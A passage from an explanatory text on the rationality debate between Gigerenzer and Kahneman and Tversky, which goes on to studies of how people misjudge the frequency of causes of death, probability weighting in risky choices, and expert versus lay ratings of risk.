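Gigerenzer drew much broader conclusions from experiments like these. In a February 1990 talk at Stanford, given at the invitation of Tversky's department, he argued that the famous errors vary with the wording of the question, that judgements about single events may not break any rule of probability, and that terms like "representativeness" name an error without explaining how people come to make it. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), his memoir of the dispute, gives the fullest account.

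Gigerenzer's evidence for the first point came from three reworked experiments. In the Linda problem, instead of asking about probability, he asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement. The conjunction error largely disappeared. The second experiment used descriptions of people supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people ignored those proportions. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, they paid attention to the proportions.

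The third experiment was about overconfidence. Psychologists test for it by asking people which of two cities is larger, such as Hyderabad or Islamabad, and how sure they are. Typically, about 80% of the answers people call certain are right. Gigerenzer's participants answered 50 such questions and then estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates showed no overconfidence.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Collins quotes both sides at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. They first said that they had discovered the effect of counts themselves. In their early work on heart attacks, 65% of people made the conjunction error when they estimated percentages of men, and 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men. Asking the two questions in the opposite order cut the figure to 11%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that counts help people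 notice that one group lies inside another. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued more ambitiously that the mind evolved to learn from cases met one at a time, and so handles counts better than percentages, which are a recent invention. Kahneman and Tversky's more modest explanation is enough to account for the data, and it also fits the finding, reviewed by Weber and colleagues, that tree diagrams and grids of icons usually help too.

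Their second point was that judgements of frequency can be biased too. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda and estimate how many belonged to various groups. Of the 36 students who estimated both the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. About 30 other students estimated only the bank tellers, and about 30 more estimated only the feminist bank tellers. The estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher. They concluded that people estimate frequencies by resemblance too, and correct themselves only when they can see both groups at once.

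Gigerenzer answered that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was like denying that a trial can show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Their argument is stronger. The comparison shows that the description of Linda inflates one estimate relative to the other, although, as with the forecasts about Poland, it can't identify which answer is wrong. The separate groups are also closer to ordinary life, where someone who reads about one frightening scenario rarely sees the broader category beside it.

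The two sides disagreed less about overconfidence than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people judge their overall score differently from their single answers, but pointed out that people generally underestimate how many answers they got right. Asking for a count therefore replaces overconfidence with underconfidence of varying size. A doctor who estimates how many of her diagnoses were right over a year might conclude that her judgement is worse than it is.

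Both sides overstated some of the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease and learned the right answer each time. Kahneman and Tversky said that people's later estimates ignored how rare the disease was. Gigerenzer replied by quoting Gluck and Bower's conclusion that base rates were "not ignored, only underused". Collins, who mostly sides with Kahneman and Tversky, thinks Gigerenzer was right about this.

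In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, tried to settle by experiment whether counts remove the conjunction error. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter, and the three agreed on the tests in advance, which Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Hertwig held that counts remove the error, and that where it persists, some readers have taken "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He proposed clearer phrases, such as "feminist bank tellers". The error persisted in some versions with counts and disappeared in others, and Hertwig and Kahneman continued to interpret it differently. The experiments did show that counts don't always remove the error and that wording makes a difference.

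### Whether a single event has a right probability

Gigerenzer's second objection draws on the frequentist view that a probability is the share of cases in a large class that turn out a certain way. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, wrote that the probability of death of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". A man belongs to many classes, such as 50-year-olds, smokers and Bavarian pub owners, and each class has its own death rate. If von Mises was right, an answer about Linda can't violate the laws of probability, because Linda is one person.

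The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, think that this argument fails on its own terms. If the question about Linda is meaningless, people should be puzzled by it, and those who give a number have still made a mistake. People also often talk about the chances of single events outside the laboratory, so they evidently find such talk meaningful.

In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Vranas (2000) reports that Gigerenzer told him he was objecting only that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed a standard for judgements about single events without defending it. They had thought he was denying that any standard applies to such judgements. Vranas then defends a standard, arguing that a person can be more or less confident that something will happen, whatever frequentists call this, and that there are reasons for that confidence to obey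 the rules of probability.

Judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts is an error partly because it makes bets that are sure to lose money seem fair. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 20% chance that she is a bank teller. They should consider it fair to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. The two deals cost them 20 cents together. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel. If she is another kind of bank teller, they owe another dollar. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. They lose at least 20 cents in every case.

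Another reason, which Vranas takes from the philosopher James Joyce, doesn't involve betting. Incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they could be, whatever happens. For example, someone might put the chance of a fire at 30% and the chance of no fire at 90%. If there is a fire, the squared gaps between these beliefs and the outcome add up to 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30, and if there is none, to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Beliefs of 20% and 80% give smaller totals in both cases, 1.28 and 0.08.

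Vranas accepts part of Gigerenzer's complaint. In one well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness to an accident says the taxi was blue. In a court's test, the witness identified colours correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or a 41% chance that the taxi was blue. But in the original wording, half of the taxis in the test were blue. A witness who knows that most taxis on the street are green may be less inclined to report blue there, so the 80% might not carry over. The rules of probability still apply, but they can't establish whether the witness is as accurate on the street as in the test, which the 41% answer assumes.

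The objection has little force for judgements about danger. A patient wants to know about her own operation, and a surgeon who repeatedly claims 99% confidence but is right 75% of the time has misled people, as Kahneman and Tversky pointed out. Choosing the reference class is still difficult in practice. One surgeon may quote the death rate for all patients and another the rate for healthy 40-year-olds, and both figures can be correct.

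### Risks that people read about and risks they experience

Gigerenzer also thinks that psychologists changed their minds about human judgement in the 1970s partly because they changed their method. In 1966 Tversky and Edwards had 24 people make 1,000 predictions each, with a device that let them learn from the results. Kahneman and Tversky later replaced such sessions with written problems that took a few minutes and gave no feedback. A 1967 review of 110 articles from the earlier research had concluded that the laws of statistics describe human inference fairly well.

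As the card-drawing experiments suggested, people treat risks differently when they learn the odds from experience. In a 2004 experiment, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev let people choose between losing 3 units for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accepted the certain loss. Others learned the odds by pressing buttons that showed sample outcomes, and most of them took the gamble.

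Small samples explain much of the gap between choices from experience and choices from printed odds. People typically drew about seven outcomes from each option before they chose. The chance of never seeing a 10% outcome in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so nearly half of them may never have seen a large loss. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig identified such sampling error as the largest cause of the gap. Some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true odds, so people also seem to weigh remembered outcomes differently from printed ones.

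Rare dangers in ordinary life work the same way. Suppose that each house on a riverbank has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years. After 20 years, 82% of households will never have had a flood, so the rate they have experienced is zero. The other 18% will have had at least one, a rate of 5% or more. The average experienced rate across all households is 1%, but most households have a record that makes the danger look smaller than it is.

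Experience teaches frequencies well when cases are plentiful and feedback is prompt, as with the imaginary physician in Gigerenzer's 1995 paper, who has seen 1,000 patients. His optimism about learning from cases applies less to rare harms such as floods, because few people experience enough of them to learn how often they happen. Somebody has to collect the cases and report the total, and the reader must again interpret a description.

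### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer's third objection was that "representativeness" and "availability" are too vague to count as explanations, because they don't let anyone predict when people will use a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky replied that much good psychology has the same weakness. The Gestalt psychologists, for example, described how people group shapes by similarity without being able to predict the grouping in every picture, and their principles lasted longer than early attempts at precise models.

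Gigerenzer wrote heuristics down as exact procedures and tested how well they predict. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options on the most useful clue and looks at the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. Suppose an engineer has to say which of two bridges is more likely to fail, and the proper weights are 4 points for cracks, 2 for age and 1 for heavy traffic. If only one bridge has cracks, it scores at least 4 and the other at most 3, so the engineer can stop there and reach the same answer as the full sum. Take-the-best always agrees with the full sum when each clue outweighs all the later ones together.

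More surprisingly, a rule can predict *better* because it ignores something. Suppose three road junctions have long-run averages of 8, 10 and 12 accidents a year. The council has to estimate these averages from last year's counts. It can use each junction's own count, or ignore the differences and use the average of the three counts for every junction.

A junction's own count is unbiased, but it varies a lot by chance. If accidents happen independently, the variance of a yearly count equals its average, so the average squared error of this method is (8 + 10 + 12) / 3 = 10. The shared average has a variance of only 30 / 9, or about 3.3. It is biased, because it tends to be 2 too high for the safest junction and 2 too low for the most dangerous. This adds (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7, for an average squared error of 6. With one year of records, the shared average is therefore more accurate,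 even though it ignores the differences between the junctions.

More data reverses the result. With ten years of records, the effect of luck falls to a tenth, and the errors become 1 for the separate records and 3 for the shared average. The simple rule is more accurate only for the first two years. A statistician who knew how much junctions usually differ could blend the two estimates and beat both. So the simple rule beats only a calculation that has to learn everything from scarce data.

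Gigerenzer reports that simple rules predicted as well as or better than complex machine-learning methods in some data sets, and that economists at the Bank of England worked with his group on a simple rule for predicting bank failures. He accepts that the rules fail in other settings, and the main aim of his programme is to find out where they work and where they fail. These findings weaken the assumption that a person who ignores information must be reasoning badly. They don't justify the answer of 80% in the mammography problem, which includes every relevant figure and leaves nothing to estimate.

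### How much the two sides really disagree

Samuels and colleagues argue that the dispute over human rationality is mostly an illusion. Apart from the rhetoric, the core claim of Kahneman and Tversky's programme is that people often break the rules of probability. Their critics' core claim is that people often follow those rules, especially when working with counts, and both claims can be true. Gigerenzer also can't deny the errors, because he wants to correct them by replacing percentages with counts.

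Gigerenzer rejected this attempt at reconciliation. He writes that Samuels and colleagues are debating how rational people are, while he disputes what rationality is. He thinks good judgement means success in the world, which following the laws of probability may or may not bring. He and two colleagues searched more than 1,000 studies of supposed biases for evidence that the inconsistencies made people poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found little or none. But these studies were mostly short laboratory experiments, which could hardly have detected such harm, and Gigerenzer himself says that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none.

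Samuels and colleagues are right about the experiments, since the two sides make nearly the same prediction about what a student will answer to a given version of the mammography problem. But Samuels and colleagues underestimate the remaining disagreement over whether a simple rule is a second-best substitute for calculation, which affects what a teacher should teach. The philosopher Polonioli finds a further tension in Gigerenzer's position. Gigerenzer complains that the laboratory problems don't represent real life, yet his group teaches people to solve similar problems. If doctors do need to interpret positive tests, at least some of the laboratory problems are realistic.

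### Steering people or teaching them

The argument has become political. A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding anything or changing the price, such as enrolling everyone in a scheme unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudges, justify them partly by citing research on biases. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) says he objects to this justification, not to nudges themselves. He thinks it depends on people being both irrational and almost impossible to educate.

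Gigerenzer uses breast screening as an example. Many countries send women a letter with an appointment already booked, and the leaflets often say that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 20%. This means that deaths over ten years fall from about 5 to 4 in every 1,000 women. Both statements are correct, but the 20% figure sounds much more impressive. The letter is meant to raise attendance, while Gigerenzer wants women to understand the benefit and decide for themselves. Hospitals and governments may not share that goal, because informed women might choose not to attend.

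He also questions whether reactions to wording are always irrational. Thaler and Sunstein think a patient should respond in the same way to "90% of patients are alive after five years" and "10% are dead". But neither sentence includes the survival rate without the operation, so a patient may reasonably take a doctor's choice of words as a hint. A review of 40 studies found that wording affected consent to surgery in mostly hypothetical choices, but found no effect on consent to medication or immunisation, or in real decisions.

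The evidence for nudges is weaker than their popularity suggests. A meta-analysis of 212 studies reported a small to medium effect, but no benefit remained in any domain after other researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. A comparison of 17 rich countries where people are organ donors unless they object with 18 where they must sign up found no difference in actual donations. These results seriously weaken general claims about nudging. Some nudges may still work, since an average over very different interventions can hide their effects, and differences in countries' hospitals and transplant services could hide an effect of the donation rules.

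Gigerenzer's case for education rests mainly on how many people succeed at interpreting risks. He says that most children in the fourth year of school can solve Bayesian problems when pictures represent the numbers, citing *Do children have Bayesian intuitions* (Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues, 2021). He also says that almost all the gynaecologists he has taught could interpret a positive mammogram after an hour. Thaler, by contrast, has said that "our ability to de-bias people is quite limited", and Kahneman has said that changing an intuition takes an enormous amount of practice.

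These statements conflict less than they seem to. The gynaecologists learned a procedure to apply when they see a percentage, but their first intuition about a positive test may have been as wrong as before. The procedure is enough for a doctor who can work through a test result on paper. It would help much less with errors that are hard to notice, such as a fear that grows after a news report, because there is no percentage to translate.

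## Surveys asking how many people die from each cause

People don't know the figures for most dangers, so they judge from what they have seen, read or heard. In the mid-1970s, a team of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, tested these judgements by asking people how many Americans die from each of 41 causes. The errors were large, many people made the same ones, and the results became standard evidence that the public misjudges risk. But part of the pattern appears whenever people estimate quantities they are unsure of, so that part is weak evidence about how people think about danger.

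### What the 1978 study asked and found

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, compared people's judgements of how often different causes kill with official death statistics for 1968 to 1973. The causes ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease and "all disease".

In the first task, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, looked at 106 pairs of causes. For each pair they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, and wrote down how many times more likely it was. In the second task, 74 other people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000.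 Both figures were about right. These are some of the average estimates (geometric means), after the researchers dropped four people with extreme answers:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by people told 50,000 die in motor accidents | Estimate by people told 1,000 die by electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
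| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People ordered the causes fairly well. The students picked the more common cause in a pair 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. This is a modest achievement, because some causes are hundreds of thousands of times more common than others, and knowing only the obvious differences, such as that cancer kills more people than botulism, is enough to get many of the pairs right.

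Respondents were much worse at estimating how many people die from each cause. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Their estimate for botulism was far too high, and their estimate for heart disease was about 30 times too low. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this pattern the primary bias.

What the researchers called the secondary bias appears when two causes are about equally common. Lightning killed slightly more Americans than tornadoes, yet both groups estimated at least five times as many deaths from tornadoes. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but both groups estimated that it killed about a quarter as many. When the researchers say people "overestimated" homicide, they mean the estimate was high for a cause of that size, though it was still below the true number. Some of the worst mistakes came when people compared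 pairs of causes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more, and their average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people.

The overestimated causes were mostly dramatic ones, such as tornadoes, floods and accidents, and the underestimated ones were mostly undramatic, such as diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed this to the availability heuristic. To check, they counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975. Suicide killed more people than homicide, but the newspaper reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, and no deaths from diabetes. Causes with more coverage tended to be the ones people overestimated for their size, with a correlation of just under 0.6. This doesn't show that the coverage caused the errors, since editors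 and readers may find the same deaths striking.

Another group of students compared how often English words occur, and another compared how many people work in various occupations. Both groups did better than the people who compared causes of death. People can evidently use large ratios when they know the subject, so reluctance to write down big numbers does not fully explain the errors about death.

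### Reference figures and people's own age group

People given 50,000 motor accident deaths as a reference figure made higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes, often about twice as high. Both groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order. The first group tended to overestimate causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and to underestimate the rest, while the other group's dividing line was around 250. A typical cause with 500 deaths a year would therefore look overestimated in the first group and underestimated in the other, so whether people exaggerate a middling risk depends partly on the reference figure they are given.

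The economists Benjamin and Dougan argued in 1997 that the survey also asked about the wrong people, since students have little use for knowing how many pensioners die of strokes but good reason to know what kills students. In 2001 they and a colleague, Buschena, had 50 students fill in the survey for the whole country and then for their own age group. The estimates for their own age group were almost free of the usual errors. This is good news if it holds up, because people mostly make decisions about their own risks.

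The 2001 finding that people judge the risks to their own age group almost without bias probably doesn't hold up. Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, suspected that the first survey in that study had influenced answers to the second, and tested this with six groups of 35 students. Three groups each filled in one survey, about either the whole population, their own age group, or people aged 40 to 44. All three overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and the students were about as wrong about their own age group as about everybody else. When students did the national survey first, their estimates for their own age group looked almost unbiased, as in the 2001 study. But so did their estimates for 40-to-44-year-olds, a group they had no special knowledge of. The students seem to have anchored on their national answers.

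Armantier did find two signs that people know more about their own risks. When the students estimated deaths in their own age group, their answers varied less from person to person, and they ranked the causes more accurately.

People also misjudge their own chances of survival. In surveys reported in *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that young people overestimate their chance of dying soon and older people overestimate their chance of living a long time. They attribute both errors to the causes of death that stand out at each age. But the primary bias would also lead us to expect both errors, because each is an overestimate of something fairly unlikely, so the survey pattern alone doesn't show that vivid causes are responsible.

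### Availability against its rivals

For almost thirty years most researchers accepted availability as the explanation without testing it against anything else. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, wrote down four possible explanations precisely enough to make predictions:

- People count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how easily they process the name of a cause, which should depend on how often they have read it. The researchers measured this by counting mentions in German newspapers, and in a second study by how quickly people recognised the name.
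- People keep a rough mental tally of the true frequencies, but their answers are pulled a little toward the average. The researchers set the pull at 10%.
- People know only the averages for broad categories, such as diseases, accidents and natural hazards.

Students in Berlin then judged the same 106 pairs with German death rates, along with pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases. On the original pairs they were right 71% of the time, close to the Oregon result. Offering some of them extra money for accurate answers made no difference.

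To predict the choices from recall, the researchers asked other people to list the deaths they knew of, and assumed that students would choose a cause more often the more deaths from it appeared on these lists. Averaged over the sets of pairs, the predictions from recalled deaths and from the slightly compressed tally both missed the actual share of students choosing each answer by about 20 percentage points. The predictions from ease of processing missed by 27 points and those from broad categories by 29.

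These results weaken the usual explanation that media coverage shapes people's judgements, because newspaper mentions predicted the choices well only for cancers. They also suggest that availability is more sensible than its reputation, since the number of deaths people could recall in their own circle had a rank correlation of 0.77 with national death rates. Families remember a death from a heart attack as well as one from a plane crash, so these counts avoid the overrepresentation of unusual deaths in newspapers.

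Hertwig and colleagues also doubt that the primary bias shows a flaw in people's thinking. They used an argument that Gigerenzer and Fiedler had made in 2004, which is easiest to see with a small example. Suppose three causes kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people a year, and three people estimate each of them, sometimes placing a cause one step too high or too low:

| Actual deaths | Three estimates | Geometric mean |
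|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10, 100 | 22 |
| 100 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100, 1,000, 1,000 | 464 |

Read this way, people overestimate the rare cause and underestimate the common one. But when the same nine answers are grouped by what people said, people seem to underestimate rare causes and overestimate common ones. Three answers were "10". Two of them were about the cause that kills 10 people and one was about the cause that kills 100, so the geometric mean of the true figures is 22 and the answers were too low on average. The answers of "1,000" were about causes that kill 464 people by the same average, so they were too high.

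The pattern in the Berlin estimates reversed in the same way when Hertwig and colleagues swapped the axes of the graph. People overestimate deaths from causes that are in fact rare, but when someone estimates that a cause kills hardly anybody, the true number is usually higher. Scatter alone would have produced two curves that were mirror images of each other. The Berlin curves were not, so scatter did not explain the whole pattern.

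### How slips of memory compress estimates

Random error can also pull estimates toward the middle as a person forms them. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine someone who judges how common an event is by going through memories and counting the ones that contain it. Each memory has a small chance, d, of being misread, so that a case looks like a non-case or the other way round. If the true proportion is p, the person correctly counts a share (1 − d) of the cases and wrongly counts a share d of the non-cases:

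expected estimate = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose d, the chance of miscounting any one memory, is 0.1, and the event appears in 2 of 100 memories. On average the person misses 0.2 of the 2 cases but wrongly counts 9.8 of the 98 non-cases, and so estimates 11.6%. If the event appears in 90 of the 100, the person counts 81 of the cases and 1 of the non-cases, and so estimates 82%. The average estimate is correct only when the true frequency is 50%. Cases and non-cases are equally likely to be miscounted, but a rare event has far more non-cases to count wrongly than cases to miss, so random errors bias the estimate upward.

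The formula accounts for other findings too. If someone splits an event into n separate parts and estimates each one, every estimate includes an extra d, so together they exceed the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d. Experiments also find that the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, and that the gap grows with the number of parts. When there are only two possibilities, such as rain and no rain, the formula predicts that the estimates add up to 100% on average, and experiments find this too.

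Costello and Watts then looked for combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, the rules of probability require that

p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) = 0

Each of the four estimates may be wrong, but the two added terms include the same extra 2d as the two subtracted terms, so the total should still be zero on average. In two experiments the average was very close to zero. Costello and Watts think this is hard to explain if people estimate each probability with a separate shortcut, because the errors of those shortcuts would have no reason to cancel.

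This is good evidence that something compresses all the estimates by the same rule, but weaker evidence that misread memories are the cause, because any straight-line compression gives the same result. If every estimate equals a + bp, the two a's that are added cancel the two that are subtracted, and the total is zero whatever produced a and b.

The formula also doesn't fit the 1978 estimates as it stands. The lowest average estimate it allows is d. About 1.9 million Americans died each year, and the estimate of 379 botulism deaths is 0.02% of that, so d could be no more than 0.02%. With so few slips, people should have put heart disease at almost exactly its true share of deaths, but their estimate was low by a factor of nearly 30. Not knowing the total doesn't seem to fully explain such errors, because Hertwig and colleagues told the Berlin students that about 850,000 Germans die each year,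 and the median estimate for heart disease was still 50,000, against a true figure of over 400,000. People seem to compress the ratios between causes, as well as each cause's share of the total. Stroke kills about 100,000 times as many people as botulism, but the general trend of the Oregon students' answers implies a ratio of only about 1,000.

### The same pattern in population shares

Americans greatly overestimate the share of the population who are immigrants, Muslim or Latino, all small groups, and underestimate the share who are white or Christian, both large groups. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, found that demographic estimates from 14 countries closely followed the pattern from laboratory studies in which people estimate proportions of any kind. People often attribute the demographic errors to xenophobia or media coverage instead,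 much as Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed the errors about homicide to news reports.

Their explanation is that people hedge. Someone with only a vague impression of a group's size shifts the answer toward what is typical of such groups. In a simplified form:

estimate = (1 − w) × impression + w × expected size

The less sure the person is, the larger w is. If a group seems to be 2% of the population, the person expects groups to be around 30%, and w is 0.3, the answer is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30, or 10.4%. If the group seems to be 90% of the population, the answer is 72%. When the expected size is 50% and w equals 2d, this formula is the same as Costello and Watts's, so researchers can't use average answers to distinguish the two explanations. Hedging is also sensible because, as with the road junctions, pulling unreliable figures toward an average usually reduces the total error.

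According to the conference paper *The psychophysics of society*, hedging accounts for most of the error in individual people's demographic estimates. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to Americans' estimates of a range of minorities. In spring 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 3,906 Americans about transgender people, gun owners, graduates, pet owners and car owners, and again found that people greatly overestimate the size of small groups.

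Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that hedging is only part of the explanation. They think rare things attract attention and stick in memory, so people already perceive a minority as larger than it is before anyone asks them for a number. They had earlier reported experiments with faces to support this. But Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, pointed out that observers also overestimate the number of blue marbles when a few are mixed with many red ones, and they dispute that knowing a group is a minority adds to the effect. If rare things do stand out in perception, the effect would apply to rare causes of death too, and it would distort what people notice as well as how they answer surveys.

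Part of the error may also arise when people turn an impression into a number. Keage and Loetscher (2018), in *Estimating everyday risk*, had 284 people mark the danger of 20 activities on a line from very low to very high risk of death, and place numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000. People who placed the numbers too far to the right also tended to rate the activities as riskier, especially the safer ones. Their higher ratings probably did not reflect greater fear of the activities.

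### Small probabilities in choices

People show a similar bias when they choose between risky options whose odds they have been told. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the 1992 version, a 1% chance of a prize has about the influence that a 5.5% chance should have, and a 90% chance has about the influence that a 71% chance should have. This is why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance against an unlikely loss. Overweighting a probability differs from overestimating it, because the person knows the chance is 1% and still acts as if it were higher.

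The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber suspected that this too comes from hedging. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), they asked people what various lotteries were worth to them and how sure they were of their answers. The less sure people were, the less their valuations changed with the odds. People who don't know what a lottery is worth give a middling answer, which is too high for a 1% chance of a prize and too low for a 90% chance. Making the lotteries harder to evaluate made people less sure and their valuations even less sensitive to the odds. Enke and Graeber found the same link when people updated their beliefs on new evidence and when they forecast economic conditions.

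*Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity* (Ryan Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with equivalent payments that carried no risk. For example, 10 of 100 boxes might each contain $25 and the rest nothing. In the lottery, a person receives the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea called a mirror, the person receives the average of all the boxes, $2.50. A mirror has a correct value that feelings about risk should not affect, yet people valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They paid too much when few boxes held money and too little when most did, and people who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average payoff with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is difficulty with the arithmetic.

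In a 2025 reply, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data and found that about three-quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. The others valued the mirrors about correctly and still showed the prospect theory pattern with the lotteries. This is a serious objection, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. But it doesn't refute all of Oprea's argument. People who pass every check are probably also the ones who find the averaging easy, so difficulty with arithmetic would be hardest to see in them. Most likely, confusion produces much of the compression in the whole sample, and people who understand the task still have a real response to risk.

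### Errors that compression cannot produce

Compression shrinks the differences between estimates but keeps the causes in the same order. In Costello and Watts's formula, a more common event always gets a higher expected estimate, as long as d is below one half. Random slips can still make one person rank two causes wrongly on one occasion, but they can't make most people do so, except by luck when the causes are nearly equal. The Oregon students' belief that accidents kill more people than strokes therefore needs another explanation, as does the gap between the estimates for tornadoes and lightning, which are about equally common.

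In 199 of the 736 pairs that Hertwig and colleagues tested, most people chose the rarer cause or disease. The slightly compressed tally could never predict a wrong majority. The number of cases people recalled predicted 162 of the 199, but it also wrongly predicted a mistaken majority in 74 other pairs, so it is far from a complete account.

Lichtenstein and colleagues' data contain the best evidence that these errors aren't random, since random errors would not repeat from one group to another. After the researchers allowed for the general compression, the students and the League members still erred in the same direction on the same pairs, and the two groups' remaining errors had a correlation of 0.90. The groups with different reference figures agreed just as closely.

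Most people can make the same error without reasoning badly if the examples they know of are unrepresentative. Few students have lost a friend to a stroke, but many know of someone who died on the road, so a student who carefully counts these deaths will underestimate strokes. A table of death rates would help the student much more than further careful thought.

Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to correct the errors with warnings instead. They told 30 students that vivid, memorable and widely reported causes often seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their judgement. These students did no better than 22 who had no warning. The researchers then showed people 19 answers from the earlier study, said that every one was badly wrong, and asked for better ones. Some also read an explanation of the likely sources of error, with worked examples. About 54% of the answers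 from those who read the explanation were closer to the truth than the earlier answers, compared with 52% from those who did not.

The groups were small, and a short written warning is a weak form of teaching. But the result is not surprising, since people don't learn how many die of diabetes from a warning about vivid causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought it more promising to correct the general compression afterwards with a formula, and to reduce the remaining errors by changing the question. Instead of guessing the number of road deaths, for example, a person could estimate the population, the number of car trips each person makes in a year and the chance of dying on one trip, and multiply them. An earlier experiment by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon had found that people make better numerical estimates when they break a question down like this.

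## Comparisons of experts with the public

The students and civic-group members who misjudged the frequency of causes of death in the Oregon surveys had no professional knowledge of the subject. People who study hazards professionally see better data, so they ought to make fewer errors. Governments rely on that assumption when they ask specialists how dangerous a chemical or a reactor is. Psychologists have compared the risk judgements of experts and the public many times since the late 1970s, but they have seldom checked both against a known answer.

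### Rating hazards by dread, novelty and control

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who had all worked on the death-frequency study, asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, smoking, handguns, surgery, X-rays and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club, whose business and professional members do community work. The fourth consisted of 15 experts on risk. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one.

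All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the danger voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new and how dreaded it is, and how likely a mishap is to kill. This use of rating scales and statistics to study how people see hazards became known as the psychometric paradigm.

Many of the qualities were correlated. For example, people usually thought that voluntary risks were also familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. Two dimensions were enough to summarize the ratings, and they looked the same in every group. Slovic's later work calls them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard has high dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high unknown risk if it seems new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. Nuclear power was at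 or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people considered them more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful.

These qualities were closely related to how risky lay people thought a hazard was. The researchers could predict the average risk ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and each group's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts rated the hazards in much the same way on the nine qualities, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of them.

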